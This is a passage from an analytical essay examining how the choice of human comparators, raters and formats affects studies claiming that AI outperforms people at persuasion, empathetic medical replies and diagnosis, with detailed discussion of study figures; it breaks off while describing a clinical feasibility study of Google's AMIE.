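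Participants' ratings of their partners fit this explanation. Slowing the AI took about 12 points each off its ratings for strength of argument and for how much participants felt they had learned. Its ratings for making participants feel understood and for being enjoyable to talk to fell by only 6 or 7 points.

The number of claims seems to have mattered more than their accuracy. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

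Still, the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about 3 to about 4.6. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and was no more persuasive. Either each human claim was more persuasive, or the debaters had other strengths that the count didn't measure. The evidence from the 13 groups is also only correlational, and persuaders who make more claims may be better in other ways.

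Liu and colleagues attributed part of Claude's advantage in their quiz to its use of words such as "completely" and "definitely". Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI used such words less than the humans did, and that adjusting for these words did not reduce its lead. Confident wording may matter more in a quiz, where a partner's certainty is a clue to the right answer, than in an argument about policy.

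### Is it fair to slow the AI down?

Whether the slowed AI is the fairer comparison depends on the claim. A campaign that replaces human texters with a chatbot has no reason to make the chatbot wait 92 seconds before replying, and the delay removes much of its effectiveness. The lead of 4 to 8 points is therefore the relevant figure for predicting what that campaign will achieve.

Slowing the AI makes sense if the claim is about skill at arguing. If the AI writes five times as many words, its success is not good evidence that it chooses its words better. With similar speed and length, the AI did about as well as champion debaters who had spent eight hours studying it, which is impressive but not superhuman.

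Speed may not explain the AI's lead over ordinary people either. The slowed AI's effect was about 9.7 points, roughly twice the 4.7 points for random laypeople. These figures come from different studies, and the AI's limits were based on debaters rather than laypeople, who may have written less. But the comparison suggests that an AI restricted to a debater's pace would still be more persuasive than a typical crowd worker.

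Another way to make the contest more equal would be to speed up the humans. The website disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could submit AI-written text, and it prevented people from typing while they waited for a reply. Both rules made the comparison cleaner but slowed the humans down. If pasting were allowed, a debater who had researched a topic for eight hours could write paragraphs in advance and paste in the relevant ones, as people who send campaign messages for a living might. The researchers didn't test this, so their human baseline represents skilled and motivated people who couldn't paste in prepared text.

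The AI's lead might also shrink considerably if the debates were spoken. The debaters typed at about 34 words a minute, while people commonly speak at around 150. At that rate, a debater could say nearly 240 words in the 95 seconds it took to type 54, and an AI would have to slow down for the listener to follow. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text.

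### Raising money for charity

In a fourth experiment, the same researchers measured donations instead of opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve.

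Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence, a ratio of 3.2. This is slightly higher than the "nearly 3x" in the abstract of the June version, but the change is very small compared with the uncertainty. The interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so if the AI's effect stays at 21.3 pence, the ratio ranges from 1.8 to 14.

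This does not mean that the AI collected three times as much money. People in the control condition could donate as well, and the 3.2 compares only what each persuader added to their donations. With C for the control group's average donation in pence, the ratio of the sums given is:

ratio of sums = (C + 21.3) / (C + 6.6)

This equals 3.2 only if the control group gave nothing. If it gave 30 pence on average, the AI collected 1.4 times as much as the canvassers.

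The main text of the paper does not report C, the average amount the canvassers collected per person, but its other results allow a rough estimate. Compared with the canvassers, the AI increased the share of people who donated by 6.0 percentage points and the average gift among donors by 12.9 pence, which together produced a lead of 14.7 pence per person. Since no more than 100% of people can donate and nobody could give more than £1, these three figures are consistent only if the canvassers collected about 28 to 59 pence per person. The AI would then have collected about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much. Each figure has a margin of error, so the true ratio could fall outside this range.

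Both ratios are legitimate. The ratio of effects describes how much more persuasive the AI was, and the ratio of sums describes how much more money the charity received. A reader who hears that an AI was three times as good at raising donations will probably think the charity received three times as much money.

The AI's advantage was much smaller months later. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers gave participants another £1 and found that neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations. In the opinion experiments, the AI's lead at follow-up was about a quarter of its original size but still statistically significant.

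### Persuaders and settings that remain untested

The experiments cover only some kinds of expert, and none tested trial lawyers or diplomats. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) distinguishes typical professionals from the best humans at a particular kind of persuasion, such as Henry Kissinger in diplomacy or Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion. The canvassers are a fair sample of typical professionals. The debaters are among the best in the world at competitive debating, which is related to, but different from, changing a stranger's mind in a private chat.

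All the human persuaders were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much real persuasion happens within existing relationships, as when a friend or a doctor sends someone a message. A friend may already have the trust that a stranger has to earn within 14 minutes. The AI's lead over a world champion whom the participant has never met is therefore weak evidence that it would out-persuade the participant's friends.

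The setting favoured long arguments as well. Participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, whereas someone who receives an unwanted political message can ignore it. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the research, limits its claim to "short text conversations" in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). Tadepalli goes further and argues that there is still no evidence that AI has this kind of persuasive power outside experiments. This limitation is separate from the choice of human baseline, since a better comparator would not show how many people would read the AI's messages at all.

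## Are chatbots more empathetic than health professionals?

In most studies of empathy, raters judge how caring a piece of text seems, so the result depends on the choice of raters as well as on the human baseline. Some studies that changed the raters or the baseline found that the AI scored no higher than the humans, or scored lower.

### The AskDocs study

Ayers and colleagues randomly selected 195 questions that a doctor had answered on the forum AskDocs in October 2022. The forum had about 474,000 members at the time, and its moderators check the volunteer doctors' credentials. In December the researchers gave each question to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and saved its answer.

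Three of a team of five health professionals read each question with both answers, in random order and without labels, for 585 evaluations in total. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of these. Its answers averaged 3.65 out of 5 for empathy, and the doctors' averaged 2.15. All five raters were coauthors of the paper, which the researchers list as a possible source of bias.

The researchers had practical reasons for using a forum. ChatGPT did not comply with US privacy rules for medical data, so they couldn't give it clinic messages that contained identifying details, and removing those details might have changed the questions. They also wanted public data that others could check. These are good reasons to use a forum, but they don't show that its volunteers are a good test of doctors' empathy.

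ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the doctors' averaged 52. About a quarter of the doctors' answers were 17 words or shorter, which leaves little room for sympathy. When one person had a headache and a lump after running into a metal bar, a doctor replied with a list of warning signs and told them to rush to the emergency room if any appeared. Three raters gave the doctor's reply a higher average score for quality than ChatGPT's much longer answer (4.67 against 4.33) but about half the score for empathy (2.33 against 4.67), and all three preferred ChatGPT's answer overall.

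To see how much length mattered, the researchers looked separately at the doctors' longer answers. Raters preferred ChatGPT in 71.4% of evaluations when the doctor's answer was longer than the median, and in 62.0% when it was among the longest quarter. ChatGPT's lead shrinks as doctors write more, but we can't tell from this what would happen at equal length, because an answer only had to be about 62 words long to be in the longest quarter. Doctors who write more may also care more about the person asking.

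### Lay raters and false labels

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, used 65 of the same questions in a study of 1,454 people in the US, recruited online. Each participant read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient, and rated the answer. ChatGPT averaged 3.25 for empathy and the doctors averaged 2.60. This 0.65-point lead is less than half the 1.5-point lead in the original study, perhaps partly because the original raters saw both answers side by side, which could make a curt one look worse.

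The researchers also told participants who had written the answer, sometimes falsely. ChatGPT's text averaged 3.65 when participants thought a doctor had written it and 3.30 when they thought a chatbot had. The doctors' text averaged 2.58 under a doctor's label and 2.33 under a chatbot's. A doctor's label raised the average by about 0.3 points, much less than the difference between the texts. These averages imply a gap of about one point between the texts, wider than the 0.65 in the overall comparison, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction. When the labels were accurate, ChatGPT still scored higher, 3.30 to 2.58.

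Research assistants who didn't know a chatbot was involved scored the answers on 13 features, such as reassurance and medical jargon. The largest difference was in how hurried the answers seemed, where the doctors averaged 2.42 out of 3 and ChatGPT 1.11. Ruben and colleagues warn that anonymous replies to strangers probably don't fairly represent how doctors treat their own patients.

### Fifteen studies with very different humans

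*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher than the humans for empathy. The review could pool data from 13 studies, a slightly different set, and found an average standardised mean difference of 0.87 in favour of AI (95% interval 0.54 to 1.20). By its calculation, a chatbot's answer has a 73% chance of seeming more empathetic than a human's.

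The average covers a wide range of results, as these nine of the 13 pooled studies show.

| Human comparator | Subject | Raters | SMD in favour of AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient relations officers | Complaints | Laypeople and health professionals | 2.08 (1.27 to 2.88) |
| Volunteer doctors on AskDocs | General health | Health professionals | 1.91 (1.67 to 2.15) |
| Surgeons | Thyroid conditions | Patients and surgeons | 1.42 (0.85 to 1.99) |
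| Plastic surgeons and other clinicians | Breast reconstruction | Medical students | 0.83 (−0.09 to 1.75) |
| Reception nurses | Outpatient queries | Laypeople and health professionals | 0.79 (0.70 to 0.87) |
| Doctors, nurses and frontline staff | Messages from their own patients | Health professionals | 0.48 (0.16 to 0.80) |
| Rheumatologists | Lupus | Patients and rheumatologists | 0.23 (−0.06 to 0.51) |
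| Neurologists | Multiple sclerosis | Patients | 0.15 (0.07 to 0.23) |
| Dermatologists | Messages from their own patients | Laypeople and doctors | −0.99 (−1.52 to −0.46) |

The AskDocs study is the best known in this field, but its result is the second largest of the 13 and far from typical. Four of the 15 studies took their material from Reddit. The three of those in the pooled result have an average SMD of 1.44, while the other ten average 0.72. These averages are not weighted by study size, and the studies also differ in their questions, models and raters. Still, the difference fits the suspicion that forum replies make an easy baseline.

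Only two of the 15 studies used replies that clinicians wrote to their own patients with access to their records, and the results conflict. In one, AI drafts were rated moderately more empathetic than replies by doctors, nurses and frontline staff. In the other, they were rated much less empathetic than replies by dermatologists. Raters who were doctors clearly found the dermatologists' replies more empathetic. Other raters did too, but the difference was not significant.

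The other study that favoured humans, also in dermatology, counted expressions of appreciation, acknowledgement and compassion instead of using ratings. It compared chats with dermatologists to chats with Med-PaLM 2, a model designed to answer medical questions. The dermatologists used more of these expressions overall, but the model used more compassionate ones. Nobody had instructed the model to be empathetic. These two small exceptions used different methods and aren't enough to conclude that dermatologists are unusually empathetic.

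Fourteen of the 15 studies measured empathy with unvalidated scales or counts, often a single question. In the other, a study of multiple sclerosis, patients rated empathy with an established ten-question measure designed for consultations. That study found the smallest lead for AI, 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50.

The breast reconstruction study tests the effect of length more directly than the AskDocs study, because its researchers obtained both full and brief answers from ChatGPT. Medical students rated the full answers as significantly more empathetic than the clinicians' answers, but their ratings of the brief answers did not differ significantly from their ratings of the clinicians'. This suggests that length contributed to the result. However, the interval in the table is wide because the study was small, so the study cannot rule out an advantage for the brief answers.

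A newer meta-analysis also found an overall lead for chatbots, but mostly from the same evidence. In *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026) pooled four studies and found an SMD of 1.02. Three of the four are also in the average that Howcroft and colleagues calculated. The fourth compared ChatGPT with specialists answering questions about inflammatory bowel disease, and their empathy scores were almost identical (3.98 for ChatGPT and 3.95 for the doctors). In excerpts from consultations with several turns, raters found ChatGPT less empathetic than the doctors.

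### Oncologists and patients disagree about the same replies

The clearest evidence that the choice of rater matters comes from cancer care in China. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, collected 4,257 records of written consultations between 17 oncologists and their patients. They gave the patients' messages to GPT-4 and asked two panels to rate its replies and the oncologists' original ones. The panels were three other oncologists and 20 people in treatment for cancer who had used this kind of messaging.

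Counting replies that scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for empathy gives the following shares.

| Type of message | Raters | Doctors | GPT-4 | Ratio of GPT-4 to doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining symptoms or test results | Oncologists | 6.4% | 76.2% | 11.9 |
| Explaining symptoms or test results | Patients | 61.6% | 56.8% | 0.9 |
| Treatment decisions | Oncologists | 30.2% | 47.2% | 1.6 |
| Treatment decisions | Patients | 70.3% | 16.9% | 0.2 |

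This study could have produced a headline ratio even larger than the 9.8 from AskDocs if it had used only the oncologists' ratings of explanations. The patients saw little difference between the same explanations and gave both a median score of 4. They clearly preferred the doctors on treatment decisions, by a median of 4 to 2.

Bai and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's long replies, which included words of comfort and lifestyle tips, gave the oncologists a "false sense of empathy" but made it hard for patients to find the important information. Trust may be another reason, since someone who distrusts a reply may be reluctant to call it caring. Patients rated 93.3% of the doctors' replies about treatment decisions as at least moderately trustworthy, compared with 50.7% of GPT-4's.

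The doctors also knew some of these patients already, while GPT-4 saw only what the patients had written. When a patient on chemotherapy complained of nausea without mentioning the treatment, GPT-4 might suggest a change of diet. This handicap would make the comparison unfair as a test of writing skill. But a patient who messages their own oncologist benefits from the oncologist's knowledge of them, so a baseline that represents patients' current alternatives should include that advantage.

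Patients don't always favour doctors, however. The patients with multiple sclerosis slightly favoured ChatGPT, and in the thyroid study ChatGPT's lead was clearer among patients than among surgeons. The cancer panel also had only 20 members, who each rated about a tenth of the records, or more than 400 consultations, so the thousands of ratings reflect the preferences of very few people.

### Doctors with time to write and a reason to be kind

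In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (Kokita, Haruna and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese study of end-of-life care, intensive-care specialists with more than ten years' experience answered 15 questions from patients or relatives in three invented cases. Unlike the AskDocs volunteers, they had explicit instructions to write clearly and empathetically. GPT-5 answered the same questions, also with instructions to be empathetic, and other specialists revised its drafts.

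Among raters who were doctors or nurses, an estimated 43.0% of scores for the doctors' answers were at least 4 out of 5, compared with 42.1% for GPT-5's answers and 85.2% for the revised drafts. The 15 lay raters gave lower scores but also rated the revised drafts highest, with 30.3% for doctors, 35.6% for GPT-5 and 75.9% for the revised drafts. The small differences between doctors and GPT-5 could easily be due to chance.

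The raters used the same five labels as in the AskDocs study, from "not empathetic" to "very empathetic". In that study, ChatGPT's share of high scores was 45.1%, close to GPT-5's share here, but the doctors' share was only 4.6%. The two studies differ in language, questions, models and raters, and they calculated the shares differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, we would expect this pattern if much of the 9.8 ratio in the AskDocs study came from doctors who weren't trying to sound empathetic.

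The specialists also wrote more than the AI, with a median of 336 Japanese characters compared with 234. Length had no detectable effect on the ratings in this study, and adjusting for it barely changed the results. This may be because length matters most when one side writes only a sentence or two, and less once both sides' responses are long enough to acknowledge how the reader feels.

The success of the revised drafts may not show a benefit specific to doctors and AI working together, because any text might improve when someone else revises it. Kokita and colleagues point out that they had no group in which one doctor revised another doctor's draft. The specialists who revised drafts were also different people from those who wrote their own answers, and may have been better writers.

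Doctors also write more when patients pay for the answer. Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, took 100 questions from a website where people pay to consult verified doctors. The doctors' answers averaged 193.5 words, nearly four times the AskDocs average, though ChatGPT's averaged 476.5 and Google's Gemini's 889.1. The researchers sorted each sentence by the emotion it expressed and found that nearly all the answers, human or AI, were mainly neutral information. They didn't collect empathy ratings, so we don't know whether the doctors' longer answers would have been rated as empathetic as the chatbots'.

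### Crisis-line responders and therapists

Doctors have many duties besides comforting people. Crisis-line responders and therapists specialise in emotional support, so they might provide a stronger baseline.

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared GPT-4 with five trained volunteers from a Toronto crisis line. The volunteers and GPT-4 each wrote replies to ten short descriptions of good and bad experiences. In an experiment with 247 raters, GPT-4's replies averaged 4.08 out of 5 for compassion and the volunteers' replies averaged 3.47. GPT-4 led by 0.83 points when raters were not told who wrote the replies and by 0.38 when the replies were accurately labelled.

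Raters found the crisis responders' replies no more compassionate than those of five laypeople. For earlier experiments in the same paper, the researchers had asked ten crowd workers to write replies and kept the work of these five, who were the best. The crisis responders were volunteers trained to help distressed callers by telephone, and that skill may not carry over to writing a single message to an imaginary person. Five volunteers also can't represent a whole profession.

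*When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) gave ChatGPT a harder test. Thirteen professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, wrote replies to 18 scenes from couple therapy. They knew they were competing with ChatGPT, had a month to write and faced no length limit. For each scene, therapists who hadn't replied to it voted for the best of the six or seven human replies. The research team picked the best of several ChatGPT replies, so both sides benefited from selection.

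The 830 raters, recruited to represent the US population, still generally scored ChatGPT higher on the qualities that successful therapies share, including empathy. They could rarely tell which replies came from a therapist. Neither haste nor indifference can explain this result. ChatGPT's instructions, which defined the desired qualities in detail, may have helped it. Only 18% of the raters had ever been in couple therapy, so most were judging without having experienced it.

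Sounding like a good therapist in one reply is also different from conducting therapy. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025), 17 licensed therapists and several chatbots responded to the same two scripted conversations. The therapists asked the client to elaborate 6.6 times on average, and the chatbots 3.4 times. The chatbots made more suggestions (7.4 against 3.0), offered more reassurance (1.6 against 0.2), and wrote more than three times as many words as the therapists.

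Therapists gain little by asking questions in single-reply tests, because the client never answers. Ruben and colleagues excluded AskDocs replies that asked for more information, since these implied that the conversation would continue. A reply that immediately offers comfort and advice will seem more complete to a rater, even if a good clinician would want to know more before offering either. After reviewing the chatbots' conversations with the therapists, Scholich and colleagues concluded that general-purpose chatbots were unsuitable for mental health support, especially in a crisis. They tested chatbots from May 2024, and newer ones may ask more questions.

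### Are hurried replies a fair test?

Critics of these comparisons argue that short written replies are a weak test of human empathy. Howick (2025), in *AI is beating doctors at empathy*, who is a coauthor of the 15-study review, accepts that the written format favours AI. Doctors can't use their voice or body language, and an AI is never short of time. (He also writes that the studies used validated measures of empathy, although the review itself found that 14 of the 15 didn't.)

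But he thinks the result still reveals something about medical care. Doctors spend about a third of their time on paperwork and records, and at least a third of general practitioners report burnout. In his words, "we've created a system that makes empathy nearly impossible." On this view, being in a hurry does not excuse the doctors' replies, because hurried replies are what patients get.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different claims. The critics are right that hurried replies can't support a claim about human ability. In the two studies that come closest to testing that claim, the intensive-care specialists matched GPT-5, while the therapists did worse than an older model. AI can therefore plausibly match or beat skilled professionals at writing a single sympathetic message. There is much less evidence about longer written conversations, and these studies did not test human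 empathy in person.

Howick's argument supports a claim about how chatbots compare with current alternatives, but only for patients who would otherwise get replies like those the raters saw. For someone with their own doctor, the relevant comparisons are with clinicians answering their own patients. Those results are mixed, and the cancer patients' ratings favoured the doctors. A clinic considering a chatbot would learn more from comparing it with its own staff's messages than from any of the published ratios.

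High ratings also don't show that patients fare better. Howcroft and colleagues cite research linking empathetic care to less pain and distress, but it concerns consultations with human practitioners. None of the studies in their review measured harms, according to Howick, and Richter and colleagues found no studies of real-world or long-term results for patients. In one study they describe, doctors judged a few of ChatGPT's answers potentially harmful, while patients rated those same answers highly useful. The human experts in that study gave harmful advice more often than ChatGPT did.

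## Which doctors do chatbots beat at diagnosis and medical advice?

Researchers can check a diagnosis against what the patient turned out to have, so diagnosis studies depend less on raters' tastes than empathy studies do. But they depend just as much on which doctors supply the baseline and what those doctors could look up, order or see.

### Generalists on the hardest published cases

The best-known ratio of AI to doctor accuracy in diagnosis comes from Microsoft. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) reported that the company's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) correctly diagnosed 80% of a set of difficult cases, four times the 20% that practising doctors diagnosed. MAI-DxO has a single language model play a panel of five doctors, who debate which question to ask or which test to order next. It reached 80% using OpenAI's o3.

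The researchers built their test from 304 cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2017 and 2025. The journal picks such cases for their difficulty and teaching value. Earlier tests had shown the AI a whole case at once, but this one revealed it in steps:

1. The doctor or AI reads two or three sentences about the patient, such as that a 52-year-old man in Argentina has a fever and is short of oxygen.
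2. They ask questions or order specific tests. Another language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and releases only what they ask for. If the file has no result for a test, the gatekeeper invents a plausible one, because a blank would hint that the test was beside the point.
3. They repeat this as often as they like, while the cost of the tests adds up.
4. They commit to one diagnosis, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 5 against the published one. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, since the patient's treatment would stay largely the same.

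The judge was also o3, so it may have favoured o3's answers. But when doctors regraded 112 of the diagnoses, they disagreed with the judge on only five, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict.

The human baseline came from 21 doctors in the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Each doctor worked alone, and the researchers told them not to use search engines, chatbots or any other online medical source. They had no time limit but averaged only 11.8 minutes per case, perhaps because the researchers had asked them to complete as many cases as possible.

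| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case | Ratio to the average doctor | Ratio to the best doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average doctor | 19.9% | $2,963 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Best doctor | 41% | – | 2.1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 | 4.3 | 2.1 |

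Most of the ratio between the AI's accuracy and the doctors' comes from o3. Microsoft's simulated panel of doctors mainly cut the cost of testing. Comparing the AI with the best doctor instead of the average one halves the ratio. Luck probably explains some of that doctor's success, but not all of it. If all 21 doctors were equally able and each completed 36 cases (the average), the top scorer would get about a third of cases correct by chance, whereas the best doctor actually got 41%.

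On rare and difficult diseases, o3 solved far more cases than generalists could from memory. But patients wouldn't necessarily get four times as many correct diagnoses from MAI-DxO as from the health system. A generalist who suspects an unusual cancer refers the patient to an oncologist, and doctors published the diagnoses that make up the answer key. The ratio also can't carry over to common illnesses. If generalists diagnosed 80% of those correctly, even a perfect AI would be only 1.25 times as accurate. None of the patients was healthy, so the test can't show how often MAI-DxO would find a disease in someone who doesn't have one.

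Nori and colleagues banned searching because the original cases are online, where doctors could have found the answers, and because some search engines now display AI-written summaries. They chose generalists because the cases cover many fields. They acknowledge that real doctors search, consult and refer, and ask whether such an AI should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, give the result less weight than externally certified results because of these restrictions and because Microsoft was testing its own product.

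This comparator is too weak for a claim about human ability, since the doctors weren't specialists and couldn't look anything up or ask anyone for help. Doctors normally can get such help, so the comparator doesn't represent most patients' current alternatives either. It is closest to the care available from an isolated doctor with few resources, a setting where Nori and colleagues think the AI could help.

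### Doctors with their usual reference sources

Studies don't need to ban searches if the cases have never been published. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) used six diagnostic cases that their owners had kept private, and five cases about management (what to do next for the patient). In earlier studies, doctors had worked through the same cases using their usual sources, such as medical reference sites and internet searches, with or without GPT-4. The new study gave the cases to OpenAI's o1-preview.

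| Who answered | Median score, diagnosis | Median score, management |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 97% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 42% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 76% | 41% |
| Doctors with their usual sources | 74% | 34% |

o1-preview's ratio against doctors who could look things up was 1.3 for diagnosis and 2.5 for management. It led by an estimated 20.2 points in diagnosis (interval −0.4 to 40.9), which just misses statistical significance. It led by an estimated 49.0 points in management (31.7 to 66.3), which is too large to dismiss even with only five cases.

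These ratios are smaller than Microsoft's, but we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the reference sources, because the cases and scoring also differ. The diagnostic scores include points for listing evidence for and against each possibility, so a doctor who named the right disease and wrote little else would lose marks. Because the doctors were mostly generalists, their results support a claim about what generalists with reference sources can do with a written case. That claim is stronger than the one Microsoft's baseline supports, but it doesn't cover specialists.

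Access to GPT-4 barely helped the doctors with diagnosis. With it, they scored 76%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Wei Xing, a University of Sheffield researcher quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, noted that doctors with GPT-4 scored about the same as GPT-4 alone on patient management, and suggested that they may have unconsciously deferred to it. The diagnostic scores are evidence against this, since doctors who copied GPT-4's answers would have scored much higher.

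### Trainees, qualified doctors and older models

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that the doctors' level of training matters in these comparisons. It pooled 83 studies of diagnosis by generative AI, published between June 2018 and June 2024. The AI was right 52.1% of the time. Seventeen of the studies also tested doctors, whom the reviewers classed as non-experts if they were still in training and as experts if they had finished it.

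| Human baseline | Doctors' lead over AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert doctors | 0.6 pp | −14.5 to 15.7 |
| All doctors | 9.9 pp | −2.3 to 22.0 |
| Expert doctors | 15.8 pp | 4.4 to 27.1 |

A reader could therefore conclude from the same research that AI is level with doctors or clearly behind them. The intervals overlap a good deal, and the comparison is partly indirect because the AI's average draws on all 83 studies and the doctors' on 17. Takita and colleagues adjusted for medical specialty and task type, but not for how hard each study's cases were. They also rated 76% of the studies as having a high risk of bias.

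By their definition, the generalists in Microsoft's study were experts too, but the AI beat them by about 60 points. One likely reason is that expertise depends on the case. Ten of the 17 studies with doctors were in radiology or ophthalmology, where the experts were probably working in their own field, whereas a family doctor faced with a rare tumour is working outside theirs.

The 15.8-point figure is also out of date because the studies tested older models. GPT-4 appeared in 54 of the 83 studies and GPT-3.5 in 40. The search for studies ended about three months before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model to reason at length before answering. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues found that, on 70 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, o1-preview's suggestions included the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, 88.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. That 15.7-point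 gain is about as large as the experts' lead over AI, although the two figures come from different cases. The claim that AI trails qualified doctors therefore applies to the models of 2023 and early 2024. The finding that AI does better against trainees than against experts should last longer, because it concerns differences between doctors.

More recent comparisons have used several kinds of doctor:

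- *Junior emergency doctors.* *Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis* tested five models on the cases of 154 real patients from a Chinese hospital. DeepSeek-V3 got the main diagnosis right in 90.0% of cases, ChatGPT-4o and Grok 3 in 86.0%, and 15 junior doctors in 77.5%. The ratio is at most 1.2. If juniors are the doctors whom patients see first, this is evidence about current alternatives, but it says little about what experienced emergency doctors can do.
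- *Two ranks in prenatal diagnosis.* In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, an attending physician (a fully qualified doctor in mid-career) scored 80%, below all three models. A more senior chief physician beat the models, particularly on questions that needed reasoning. This is closer to a test of human ability, but with one doctor at each rank, the difference could be between two individuals rather than two ranks.
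- *Practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine.* Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, compared 16 models with 60 practitioners on 60 real outpatient cases. The best general-purpose models scored higher. These doctors were working in their own field, which makes them a better comparator for human ability than generalists would be. However, the scores came from five senior practitioners' opinions of written reports, so they partly measure how well an answer reads to a senior colleague.

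### Second opinions on emergency patients

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues also tested AI on the records of 79 real patients admitted to a Boston hospital through its emergency department. This experiment got most of the attention when the journal Science published the paper in April 2026. OpenAI's o1 and two attending physicians read the same text from three points in each patient's stay and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing who had written them, and could hardly ever tell. The preprint gives these shares of lists that contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it:

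| Point in the patient's stay | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor | o1's lead over the better doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% | 11.4 pp |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% | 8.8 pp |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% | 3.8 pp |

The Science version covers 76 patients and reports 67% for o1 at triage, compared with 55% and 50% for the doctors, according to the Science Media Centre. Its title no longer contains the word "superhuman".

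Fortune (2026) quotes a senior coauthor, Arjun Manrai, as saying that the model "eclipsed both prior models and our physician baselines". In this experiment, the baseline was two physicians, and the number of patients was also small. A rough calculation that treats the lists as independent gives an interval of about −4 to 27 points for the 11.4-point lead, though matching the answers patient by patient might narrow it.

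The two doctors were specialists in internal medicine, not emergency medicine, and never saw the patients. The study did not compare o1 with the emergency doctors who did see them. Those doctors helped o1, because from the second point onwards the records included their examination findings and reasoning. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey, another of the Science Media Centre's experts, therefore objected to a press release saying that the AI had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions".

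Comparing o1 with an internist suits a narrower claim, that o1 gives a better second opinion from the notes than an internist does. That could be useful, especially at triage, where o1's lead was largest and doctors know least about the patient. But in a busy department, the alternative to an AI second opinion is often no second opinion, and the study didn't test whether having one improves care.

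### AMIE, from typed consultations to a clinic

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) interviews patients instead of reading their notes. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared AMIE with 20 primary care doctors in typed consultations with actors who played patients in 159 scenarios. Specialist doctors rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. AMIE's diagnoses were also more accurate, whether the researchers counted only the first suggestion or the whole list.

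Primary care doctors don't usually consult by live text chat, and Tu and colleagues warn that their study doesn't represent normal practice, even in telemedicine. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, a follow-up about repeat visits, says Google's researchers kept the format because text is convenient for a chatbot and makes consultations more uniform, and because video would make it much harder to hide from the raters which side was the AI.

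One result suggests that having to type can't fully explain the doctors' lower accuracy in diagnosis compared with AMIE. When Tu and colleagues gave AMIE the transcripts of the doctors' consultations, an automated grader found its diagnoses about as accurate as those from its own conversations, and more accurate than the doctors'. The doctors had evidently obtained enough information by text but diagnosed less accurately from it. Typing may still have distracted them, and there is no similar check on the ratings for manner and rapport. The baseline supports a claim about how AMIE compares with current alternatives only where the alternative is a doctor on a text chat.

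In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), clinicians worked as they normally do. Patients with an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic had a text conversation with AMIE, then saw a clinician, in person or remotely, up to five days later. Most patients had appointments with attending physicians, and the rest with doctors in training or nurse practitioners. The clinicians could examine the patient and read the medical records. They also received the transcript of AMIE's conversation and its list of possible diagnoses.

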